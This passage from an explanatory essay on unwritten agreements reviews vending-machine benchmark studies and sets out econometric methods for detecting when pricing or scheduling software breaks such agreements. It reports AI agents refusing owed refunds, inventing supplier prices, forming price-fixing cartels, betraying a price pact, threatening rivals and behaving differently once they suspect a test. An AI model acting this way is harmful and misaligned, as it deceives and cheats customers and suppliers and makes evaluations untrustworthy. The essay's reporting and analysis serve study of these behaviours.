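| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Paid all | Quoted real prices | Little or no price-fixing |
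| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Paid almost none | Invented quotes | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid some | No lies found | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most | Invented quotes | No price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused | Invented quotes | Rejected price-fixing |

OpenAI's two GPT models were the only ones in the table that regularly paid refunds. All six models had the same task and scoring, so the profit motive alone can't explain the difference. It presumably comes from how their developers trained them.

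How an agent treats competitors also doesn't predict how it treats customers or suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered colluding with rivals about thirty times and rejected it every time, yet refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices for months. A developer that checked only for price-fixing would have concluded that Opus 5.5 behaved well.

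### Does a breach pay?

In the solo runs, the models that refused refunds mostly earned more than the two that paid them. The result reversed when the same models competed directly in the arena. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each received hundreds of refund requests there, and GPT-5.5 paid all of its own and still made more money. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson calls GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and says it won by charging less. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the July round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

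Refunds were too small to decide most of these contests. Opus 5 reportedly paid $8.54 in refunds over six arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Refusing refunds was reportedly worth at most about $424 a run, or 6 percent of what Opus 5 finished with. In the solo runs, Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by $1,563, so most of its lead must have come from something other than refusing refunds.

A model would increase its earnings far more by getting lower prices from suppliers than by cheating customers like Bonnie. Andon Labs found that the best models work steadily all year and get good prices on stock. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites the startup's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, several times what any model in the table made.

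Lying to suppliers may therefore be more tempting than refusing refunds. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. Over 2,000 sodas, that lie would save $700. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest balance in September 2026 at $15,515, never lied, according to Andon Labs. The startup counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and did lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The best result so far thus didn't require lying to suppliers, though this doesn't show how Astra treated customers.

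Some models behaved better and earned less, but the better behavior does not seem to have caused the lower earnings. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 no longer lied about refunds and colluded on prices less often than earlier Claude models. It did much worse than Opus 4.7 because it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and often left its machine mostly empty. Petersson connects the drop to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of training meant to teach business skills. That training might also have taught earlier models dishonest business tactics, in which case removing it would explain both the better behavior and the lower earnings. Opus 5.5, which gave up price-fixing, also earned less than Opus 5 in solo runs, but the lack of price-fixing can't explain that difference because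 a solo run has no rivals to collude with.

The operator still gains $3.50 each time it refuses a refund, if the customer can do nothing about it. The results show that a model can do well without that money, but that a model scored only on its balance has a small, constant reason to keep it.

### Promises between agents

The arena also tests whether language models keep agreements that nobody enforces. In the July round, the competing models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it, calling the move competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be punished.

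The condition for keeping a promise explains why this agreement was fragile. Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose that each of three machines would sell 10 bottles a day at $2.15, for a profit of $6.50. A model that charges $2.14 could sell all 30 bottles and make $19.20, so the temptation to undercut is $12.70. If its rivals respond by matching the new price, it makes only 10 cents a day less than under the agreement, and it takes 127 days for those losses to cancel the first day's gain. If they respond by selling at cost, it makes $6.50 a day less, and the losses cancel the gain within two days.

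Some AI agents can use threats to hold a cartel together, as people do. Opus 4.8 threatened a rival with a price war, saying that Opus 4.8 and another model had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would run out of money first. In another case, Opus 4.8 agreed with its competitors to raise drink prices by about 34 percent, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly".

Models differ in how often they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the startup's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

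Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control his prices. An earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview, did this, according to Sources. The model's position resembles that of a landlord whose tenant would find it expensive to move, except that the model deliberately creates the dependence.

These agreements are between rivals, who gain from each other's losses, so they don't show how a model would treat a partner who had been generous to it. In the laboratory labor markets described earlier, people repaid a high wage with extra effort even when they would never meet the employer again. Putting language models in the roles of firm and worker would test more directly whether they do anything similar, especially if only some pairs were told they would meet again.

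### Customers who can't leave angry

The test's main weakness as evidence about unwritten agreements is that its customers may not punish a breach. The influences on sales that Andon Labs names don't include how the machine treated customers in the past. If refusing a refund has no effect on later sales, the relationship value is zero, and even a perfectly patient profit maximizer would refuse every refund. In that case, the test can show whether a model pays what it owes when refusing wouldn't reduce later sales, but not whether it would protect a valuable reputation.

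Even if customers remembered a refusal, the simulation ends after a year, so one in the last week could lose at most a few days of sales. A real owner would expect the machine to still be there the following year.

The models' reasons for behaving well also matter, because a model that does so only out of fear would stop paying refunds once it worked out that customers couldn't retaliate. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually seemed to fear the consequences. It once turned down collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had written that ethics and integrity mattered more to it than short-term gains.

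Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided behavior that others could easily detect rather than behavior that did the most harm. An unpaid refund of a few dollars is very hard to detect.

Models may also treat customers badly because the customers aren't real. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This reasoning is hard to fault, since nobody lost any real money. One can also see the test as a game like Diplomacy, in which players expect one another to lie, although nobody told the models that deceit was part of this game. Many people playing shopkeeper would still refund an imaginary customer.

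Suspecting a test can distort a model's results in other ways. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, recognized the test and recalled details from the original paper on it, such as how sales respond to price. It interpreted customers' complaints as test questions and a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It also bargained weakly and placed small orders that got no wholesale discount, and it came twelfth. A model that suspects a test might pay a refund to impress the examiner or withhold one because no one is hurt, so it isn't clear which way the bias runs.

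The number of runs is also small. Opus 5's solo average of $11,182 has a margin of about $2,100 either way, so the difference from Opus 4.7's $10,937 could be chance. The evidence on conduct is stronger than the evidence on profit because one run can contain hundreds of refund requests, and a model is unlikely to refuse nearly all of them by chance.

### Real shops gave things away

When Andon Labs let earlier models run real machines, customers had the opposite experience. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions also told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the first models in charge of that machine gave products away, turned down good deals and claimed to have a body.

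The office staff found ways to take advantage. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the startup's founders, mentions that a person briefly became the shop's chief executive through a rigged election. The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar kiosk in its offices, with one agent as shopkeeper and another as its boss. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

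By August 2025 the startup had seven real machines, more than $14,000 in total sales and over 500 users, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Six models had run the machines. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a machine at a profit.

A change in setting, and not just the models getting better at business, may explain why they seemed to go from too kind to ruthless. The office customers were real people who could argue, plead and joke with the agent for as long as they liked, and many probably enjoyed seeing what they could get. Bonnie could only send emails written by a program.

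A newer model was still easy to exploit when it faced real people. In April 2026 Andon Labs put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a café in Stockholm. A customer wrote that he had a 99 percent discount and asked how to use it, and the agent told him to mention it to the barista. The café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which was much harder to fool. It also refused to give free food to an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers, though Petersson thought the trade might have been a good deal.

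Giving a discount to anyone who asks isn't the same as keeping an unwritten agreement. The regulars who paid full price for their coffee might well have felt cheated if they had heard about it. A shop that gives away too much also closes and can't keep any of its promises. Customers rely on a manager who can tell a fair complaint from an attempt to take advantage, and so far the agents have tended to be either too generous or too strict.

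### What the real shops can't show yet

The café and Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, have customers who can decide not to come back. The agents also advertised jobs, interviewed people by phone and hired workers, who may come to rely on steady hours or fair treatment.

But these businesses are too small and new to show whether they lose sales when they break an unwritten agreement. From early March to late June 2026, Andon Market made 512 sales, or fewer than five a day, and took in $17,194. Running the AI models cost $15,744. If the shop lost a dozen regulars, no one could tell that from an ordinary slow month. Comparing the café's managers is also difficult, because Gemini ran it while newspapers were writing about its opening and GPT-5.5 took over after the publicity had faded.

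The agents may also miss the signs of a breach. When the startup asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that they were the best possible because there had been no sales at other times, but the café had never been open at other times. An agent that reasons this way could refuse a customer a refund, see no further complaints and conclude that she didn't mind, when she had stopped coming.

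Petersson's team is trying to combine the realism of a shop with the repeatability of a simulation. It copies a real business's history up to a chosen moment and lets different models continue from there. In its first published example, Gemini had been running a radio station and had played a Nazi-era German army marching song at a listener's request. The team replayed that request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Petersson reports that the models showed much less suspicion of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

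The same method could replay a real customer's refund request to measure how often each model refuses when it has evidence that the customer is real. The customer's reaction would still be simulated, so the test couldn't measure how much business a company would lose by refusing.

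## How could a broken unwritten agreement be detected?

Andon Labs could tell that Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated Bonnie because it had the model's emails and reasoning. An outsider who suspects a real firm usually has only prices, hours or pay to examine, and no written promise to compare them with. To show a breach, the outsider needs evidence that customers or workers had an expectation before the firm adopted the software, that they relied on that expectation, and that the software violated it and left them worse off.

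### Expectation, reliance and harm

Suppose the oil dealer has kept the same markup for ten winters. He then installs a pricing program, which raises his price from $4.00 to $5.60 a gallon during a January shortage. His old prices are evidence of what customers expected, especially if one of those winters brought a shortage but no increase in the wholesale price. He could have profited from his customers' need that winter, and he didn't. A survey of customers from before he installed the program would be better evidence.

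Customers' behavior can show whether they relied on the dealer. Those who trusted him might have left their tanks half empty in October, when oil cost $3.80 a gallon, and called no other dealer in January. If they start filling up in October once they know about the program, they were probably counting on him before. Relying on him cost them $1.80 a gallon, since they would have bought in October if they had known.

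A clear notice can change what customers expect, as the FTC recognizes in its proposed policy, so a researcher needs to know when any notice was given and when the software came into use. Someone who became a customer after a clear notice can hardly claim to have relied on the old terms, but a driver who bought a car for the job before the notice might be able to.

A price change alone doesn't prove that a firm has broken an unwritten agreement. Gagnon and López-Salido (2014), in *Small Price Responses to Large Demand Shocks*, analyzed weekly data from more than 1,500 American supermarkets. About 30 percent of items changed price in a typical week, and sales and promotions caused two-thirds of the changes. More frequent changes can also help customers, as when a store marks down food before it spoils. A firm can also break an agreement while keeping its prices steady, for example by cutting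 its workers' hours or no longer paying refunds.

Four patterns are more informative signs of a broken agreement: prices start to follow demand, prices start to rise the longer a customer stays, workers' income starts to rise and fall with how well the firm is doing, and people leave after profits jump.

### Does the price follow demand or cost?

Under dual entitlement, a firm may pass on its costs but shouldn't profit from a shortage. A breach should therefore raise the pass-through of demand but not of cost. A researcher can estimate both by fitting this equation to a store's records from before and after it adopts the software:

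price change = a × demand change + b × cost change

All changes are percentages. If a is 0.1, a 10 percent rise in demand raises the price by 1 percent. The number of items sold is a poor measure of demand, because a higher price reduces sales. Demand and cost also often move together. The researcher therefore needs events that change demand for reasons unrelated to the store's prices or costs.

Gagnon and López-Salido found several large shifts in demand. In October 2003, a labor dispute lasting almost five months began at supermarkets in Southern California. The affected stores stayed open, but many shoppers would not cross a picket line. Sales fell by half at those stores and rose by a third at others. Prices rose by about 2 percent in both groups, then fell by half that amount. At the busier stores, the price increase was about 6 percent of the increase in demand, but stores that had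 lost half their sales raised prices just as much, so demand explains little of the increase. Hurricane Katrina displaced about a million people in 2005, and stores in the New Orleans and Mississippi samples sold about 20 percent more than usual but hardly raised their prices.

These supermarkets behaved as Okun would have predicted, but they may not have been keeping an agreement. Gagnon and López-Salido suggest that a supermarket's cost per item stays about the same when it sells more, and that stores match their local rivals. If so, a store may have little reason to raise prices when more people come in. This test is more informative where supplies run out, as with shovels after a storm, because a firm that ignored its regular customers would then charge more.

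### An invented example

Suppose a hardware chain installs pricing software in half of its stores. Researchers could estimate pass-through using storms and wholesale price changes from the two years before the installation and the two years after.

| Pass-through | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, stores with the software | 10% | 50% |
| Demand, other stores | 10% | 10% |
| Cost, stores with the software | 70% | 70% |
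| Cost, other stores | 70% | 70% |

The estimated effect on demand pass-through is (50 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 40 percentage points. When a storm raises demand for a $20 shovel by 30 percent, a store with the software now adds $3 to the price, up from 60 cents.

The other stores matter because something else might have changed at the same time. If their demand pass-through had also risen, from 10 to 40 percent, the software would account for only 10 points of the 40-point rise in the stores that used it. The cost figures matter because if cost pass-through in those stores had risen too, from 70 to 100 percent, the software might just have been reacting more to everything.

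Few storms occur in two years, so the estimates are uncertain. If each of the four demand figures has a margin of error of 10 points, and the errors are independent, the margin for the effect is 20 points (the square root of 4 × 10²). The true effect is then probably between 20 and 60 points.

Even an exact figure of 40 would show only that the software made prices follow demand. At a store that sells mostly to tourists, nobody may have relied on steady prices. At a neighborhood store whose regulars had said in a survey that it never charged more after a storm, the same figure would be strong evidence of a breach.

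The comparison can also miss a real effect. If the stores without the software match the prices of those with it, pass-through rises in both groups and the difference shrinks. The difference also shrinks if a chain sets one price for all its stores. In Gagnon and López-Salido's data, 71 percent of prices equaled the chain's most common price for that item in the same market. The study of electronic shelf labels described earlier has this weakness, since UC San Diego reports that prices usually changed across the whole chain.

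### Do customers pay more the longer they stay?

The FCA could measure price walking because it had insurers' own data. Someone with less data might compare the average prices that new and long-standing customers pay, but this can wrongly suggest price walking. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, half of whom pay £200 and half £300 from the start. Those paying £200 shop around more, and 40 of them leave within five years, compared with 10 of those paying £300. The average price among the remaining customers is £280, up from £250, though nobody's price has changed.

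Following the same people over time avoids this mistake but creates another. Each year that passes adds a year to every customer's stay, so a general rise in prices looks like a penalty for loyalty. It is therefore best to compare a customer's renewal price with what the firm would charge a new customer with the same details on the same day. If a customer pays £300 to renew her home insurance and a new customer would pay £240, inflation and the risk of insuring her house are unlikely to explain the £60 difference.

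An introductory discount might explain part of the gap. To blame new software, a researcher would have to show that the gap widened more with each year of a customer's stay after the firm adopted the software than before, and that similar firms without the software saw no such change.

### Who bears the firm's bad years?

If an employer insures its workers, their pay should not fall when the firm has a bad year. Guiso, Pistaferri and Schivardi tested this in *Insurance within the Firm* (2005) by matching the accounts of thousands of Italian firms from 1982 to 1994 with the social security records of a random sample of their workers.

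They first removed changes that affected a whole industry or the whole economy. A firm's owners can't escape those by spreading their investments, and wages might follow them simply because the market wage had changed. This left unexpected changes in the firm's own value added, which is its sales minus what it spent on materials and other bought-in inputs. They then split these into temporary and permanent changes:

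effect on pay = θP × permanent change + θT × temporary change

A θ of 0 means the firm insures its workers fully, and a θ of 1 means it doesn't insure them at all.

Nobody can see directly whether a change is permanent, but later years reveal it. Suppose that a firm's value added goes from 100 to 110 and then back to 100. The yearly changes of +10 and −10 cancel out. If it stays at 110, they add up to +10. Write Δv for the unexpected change in value added and Δw for the unexpected change in pay, with a subscript for the year. Then

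θT = cov(Δwₜ, Δvₜ₊₁) / cov(Δvₜ, Δvₜ₊₁)

θP = cov(Δwₜ, S) / cov(Δvₜ, S), where S = Δvₜ₋₁ + Δvₜ + Δvₜ₊₁

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two things move together. The first formula picks out pay changes that accompany gains or losses that are about to reverse. The second uses a three-year sum, in which this year's temporary changes cancel.

The estimate of θT, the effect of temporary changes in a firm's value added on pay, was 0.005, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of θP, the effect of permanent changes, was 0.07, so a firm whose value added permanently fell by 10 percent cut pay by only 0.7 percent. Guiso and colleagues calculate that workers would give up about 9 percent of their wages for this protection. *The insurance role of the firm* (Guiso and Pistaferri, 2019) compares similar studies from other countries. Estimates of θP ranged from 0.014 in Sweden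 to 0.14 in the United States, while temporary changes had little effect on pay in any country.

To test software's effect, a researcher would estimate both figures before and after firms adopted it, and see whether the figures rose more than at other firms. The results depend heavily on how pay is measured. The Italian estimates cover people who kept their jobs, and Guiso and Pistaferri warn that they may overstate the insurance at firms that respond to trouble with layoffs or shorter hours. In the clothing store described earlier, a 10 percent fall in expected sales cost part-timers 14 percent of their weekly pay, but their hourly wage didn't change. A researcher who looked only at wage rates would therefore find full insurance, even though a temporary fall in sales cut weekly pay by a larger percentage than sales fell.

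A higher θ can also be good for workers, because it may mean that the firm shares its gains with them. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire studied firms that appointed managers with business degrees. Within five years, wages fell by 6 percent in the United States and 3 percent in Denmark, though the firms didn't grow any faster. When foreign demand for a firm's products rose, other managers shared the extra profit with workers, but those with business degrees did not. Sharing none of the gains pushes θ toward zero, so these managers could appear to insure workers better even while cutting their wages.

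Researchers should estimate the response to good and bad news separately. Wang and Young (2025), in *The Distributional Effects of Firm Demand Changes*, use American tax records linking firms to their workers and owners to ask whether those who gain when demand rises also lose when it falls. Researchers also need news that affects one firm but not its neighbors. Garin and Silvério (2018), in *How Responsive are Wages to Demand within the Firm?*, use the 2008 recession, which hurt Portuguese exporters to different degrees depending on which countries they had been selling to. These differences predicted hiring and payroll at the affected firms but not at rival employers nearby.

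### Do people leave after the gain?

If pricing software breaks an unwritten agreement and the breach angers people, the firm's profits should jump when it adopts the software, and customers and workers should then start to leave. In Okun's account, customers leave gradually as word spreads, so a study needs to track them for at least a year.

Any price increase drives some people away, whether or not it breaks an agreement. A customer who left only because of the price should return when it comes down, while one who no longer trusts the firm may stay away, or stop buying things whose prices never changed, as customers did in Anderson and Simester's experiment. But customers can also stay away because they have got used to shopping elsewhere. After the long dispute in Southern California, the affected supermarkets won back only four-fifths of their lost business, although they had not overcharged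 anyone. After a dispute in St. Louis that lasted less than a month, customers came back immediately.

A firm may have broken an unwritten agreement even if nobody leaves, because the people affected may not have noticed or may have had nowhere else to go. British insurers made the most money from customers who stayed. Checking whether people leave works best for customers and workers with good alternatives.

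The firm itself can measure departures more precisely with a holdout group, a random set of customers who keep the old prices for a year or two. Suppose it has 100,000 customers and puts 5,000 in the holdout. If 10 percent of the holdout and 12 percent of the others leave in a year, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.9, so the firm can be fairly sure that the new prices are driving people away. With only 500 in the holdout, the margin would be about 2.6 points, and the firm could easily miss the effect.

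A holdout costs the firm the extra revenue it could have earned from that group. The firm also has little reason to publish the result, so outsiders may see it only if a regulator or court demands it.

### Working out when the software arrived

Most of these tests compare firms that have the software with firms that don't. They work best when firms adopt it at different times, because those that haven't adopted it yet show what would have happened without it. However, firms seldom announce when they adopt the software.

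Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used price data to infer which German gas stations had adopted pricing software. They looked for abrupt breaks in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the sharpest break. Because a single break could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when such software had become widely available in Germany.

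Stations that adopted the software might also have had better managers or been in changing neighborhoods, so Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for software, and that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, according to a 2023 summary by two of them. In markets with two or three stations that all adopted, margins were almost 40 percent higher than where none did. The method could still mislead if a brand changed its whole pricing strategy when it bought the software.

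The estimates also depend on which behaviors count as signs of adoption. A January 2021 version of the paper used three signs, including the average size of price changes but not the responses to oil or weather. It classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters and estimated the increase in margins at 9 percent.

A study of breach could not simply copy this method, because responses to oil prices and weather are close to the pass-through of cost and demand that it would measure. If researchers identify adopters partly by their stronger response to the weather, they can't present that response as a finding about adopters. They would need to date the software's adoption from something other than prices, such as invoices, vendors' client lists or staff announcements. The gas station results are also not evidence of a breach, because Assad and colleagues attribute the higher margins to weaker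 competition, which costs drivers money whether or not they had relied on a station's restraint.

A public record could show when companies changed the rules in software that manages workers. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) calls on companies to keep a register of every algorithm that affects pay, shifts or the assignment of work. Each entry would explain in plain language what the algorithm is for, what data it uses and how much each input matters. If companies also kept the old entries, researchers could compare them with the new ones to find changes.

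### Comparing what different people are offered

Paired shoppers, like the volunteers who checked Instacart's prices, can show that two people get different prices at the same moment, but not why. Simulated accounts can help explain the difference. A researcher creates pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect, such as a six-month history of weekly purchases from the store, and has both request the same item at the same time.

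Suppose 100 pairs get different prices. If the store sets prices at random, the regular customer should get the higher price about 50 times. If she gets it 70 times or more, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because random pricing would produce such a result in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tests.

A store might recognize a researcher's fake accounts, and the researcher can't create ten years of real purchases in a few weeks. Evidence about long relationships therefore has to come from real people's records. Uber drivers used data protection law to get theirs. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to tell a customer when it has used a consumer report to charge her more, and she can then get a free copy of the report. The requirement doesn't cover prices based only on a store's own records. People who volunteer their records may not be typical, so a study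 should also recruit people at random from a list of all customers or workers.

### Asking people what they expected

Organizational psychologists use the term "psychological contract" for what a worker believes she and her employer owe each other. They survey workers about whether the employer has kept its promises, and often ask separately whether the worker feels angry or betrayed. A worker may not resent a broken promise if she thinks her employer had a good reason for breaking it.

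To study whether software breaks an unwritten agreement, a researcher would ask workers what they expect from their employer before the software arrives and again afterwards. The earlier questions should cover particular events, such as what the store would do with their hours in a slow week or how late it would change a shift. Without those earlier answers, a worker who has just lost a shift may sincerely remember a promise that nobody made. The researcher could ask customers similar questions, such as what they expect to pay after a snowstorm.

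Surveys are better at measuring expectations than at identifying breaches. A policyholder who doesn't know that new customers pay less won't report a broken promise. A customer will report one if she thinks her baker has raised his markup, even if he has only passed on the higher cost of flour. Detecting a breach therefore requires comparing survey answers with records of prices, hours and costs.

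### What employers did after hostile takeovers

Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark (1992), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?*, used company records to test Shleifer and Summers's claim that hostile buyers profit by breaking implicit contracts. Under such a contract, a firm may pay workers less than they produce when they are new and more when they are senior, which gives them a reason to work well and stay. A new owner can then save money by getting rid of senior workers.

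Gokhale and colleagues used a salary survey of large employers in Cleveland, Cincinnati and Pittsburgh from 1980 to 1991. For each employer they measured how steeply pay rose from one level of a job to the next and how many of the staff were at the senior levels. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of how much the employer was paying for seniority. They also measured whether each employer paid high wages overall for the jobs it had.

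Employers that paid more for seniority were not significantly more likely to become takeover targets. However, the measure of pay for seniority fell after the six hostile takeovers, but not significantly after the 14 friendly mergers. Pay scales stayed about as steep as before, but there were fewer people in senior positions. Personnel officers at five of the companies all described thinning out middle management, and three said a substantial number of people had been laid off or fired.

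Average wages for a given job rose after the hostile takeovers, so anyone looking only at wage levels would have concluded that workers had gained. A study of scheduling or pay software could mislead in the same way if it left out who still had a job and how many hours they worked.

The friendly mergers are a useful comparison because they also brought change but were less likely to remove the managers who had made the promises. A study of pricing software could use a similar comparison group: stores that installed a new stock-control system, which disrupts a store without setting its prices.

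Six takeovers is a very small sample, and the main result was only modestly significant until the analysis accounted for the time since each takeover. Gokhale and colleagues also had no evidence of what any worker had been told. Some of the middle managers may have been unnecessary, in which case dismissing them would have made the company more efficient as well as breaking a promise to them. On the other hand, employers that had fired many older workers may have been the most likely to stop answering the survey, which would have hidden the worst cases.

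### False alarms and changing expectations

A firm that has kept the agreement can still fail one of these tests. A storm may force a store to pay overtime and order shovels by express delivery. If the store raises its price to cover those costs and the researcher leaves them out, the increase looks like a response to demand. Similarly, food prices in New Orleans rose slightly more than the national average after Katrina, and Gagnon and López-Salido could not rule out supply disruptions as the cause.

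Running several tests on many firms also produces false alarms by chance. Suppose 200 firms have all kept their agreements, and each of the four tests has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a firm. If the tests are independent, about 37 firms will fail at least one, but only about 3 will fail two or more. Requiring two failed tests would therefore avoid most of these false alarms, though it would miss some real breaches, especially of agreements with captive customers, who don't leave.

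Selection is harder to deal with. A firm may buy pricing software because it has already decided to stop honoring the unwritten agreement, perhaps under a new chief executive, in which case the software carries out the breach but didn't cause it. Researchers can check whether adopters' prices were changing before they adopted the software. They can also look for firms that had little choice, such as franchises whose headquarters imposed the software on all of them at once.

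Customers or workers may also change their expectations during the study. Suppose 80 percent of customers expect steady prices before stores adopt the software. A year later, only 40 percent do in towns where stores adopted it, compared with 75 percent elsewhere. A researcher who measured expectations only at the end would conclude that most customers in the adopting towns weren't relying on steady prices, when the software had probably caused them to stop. If the share had fallen to 40 percent everywhere, something else would have changed the norm, and later price increases would be weaker evidence of a breach.

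Researchers should judge each person's treatment by what she expected when she committed herself, for instance by signing a lease or turning down another job. They should also find and interview people who have left, because those who stayed may have minded least.
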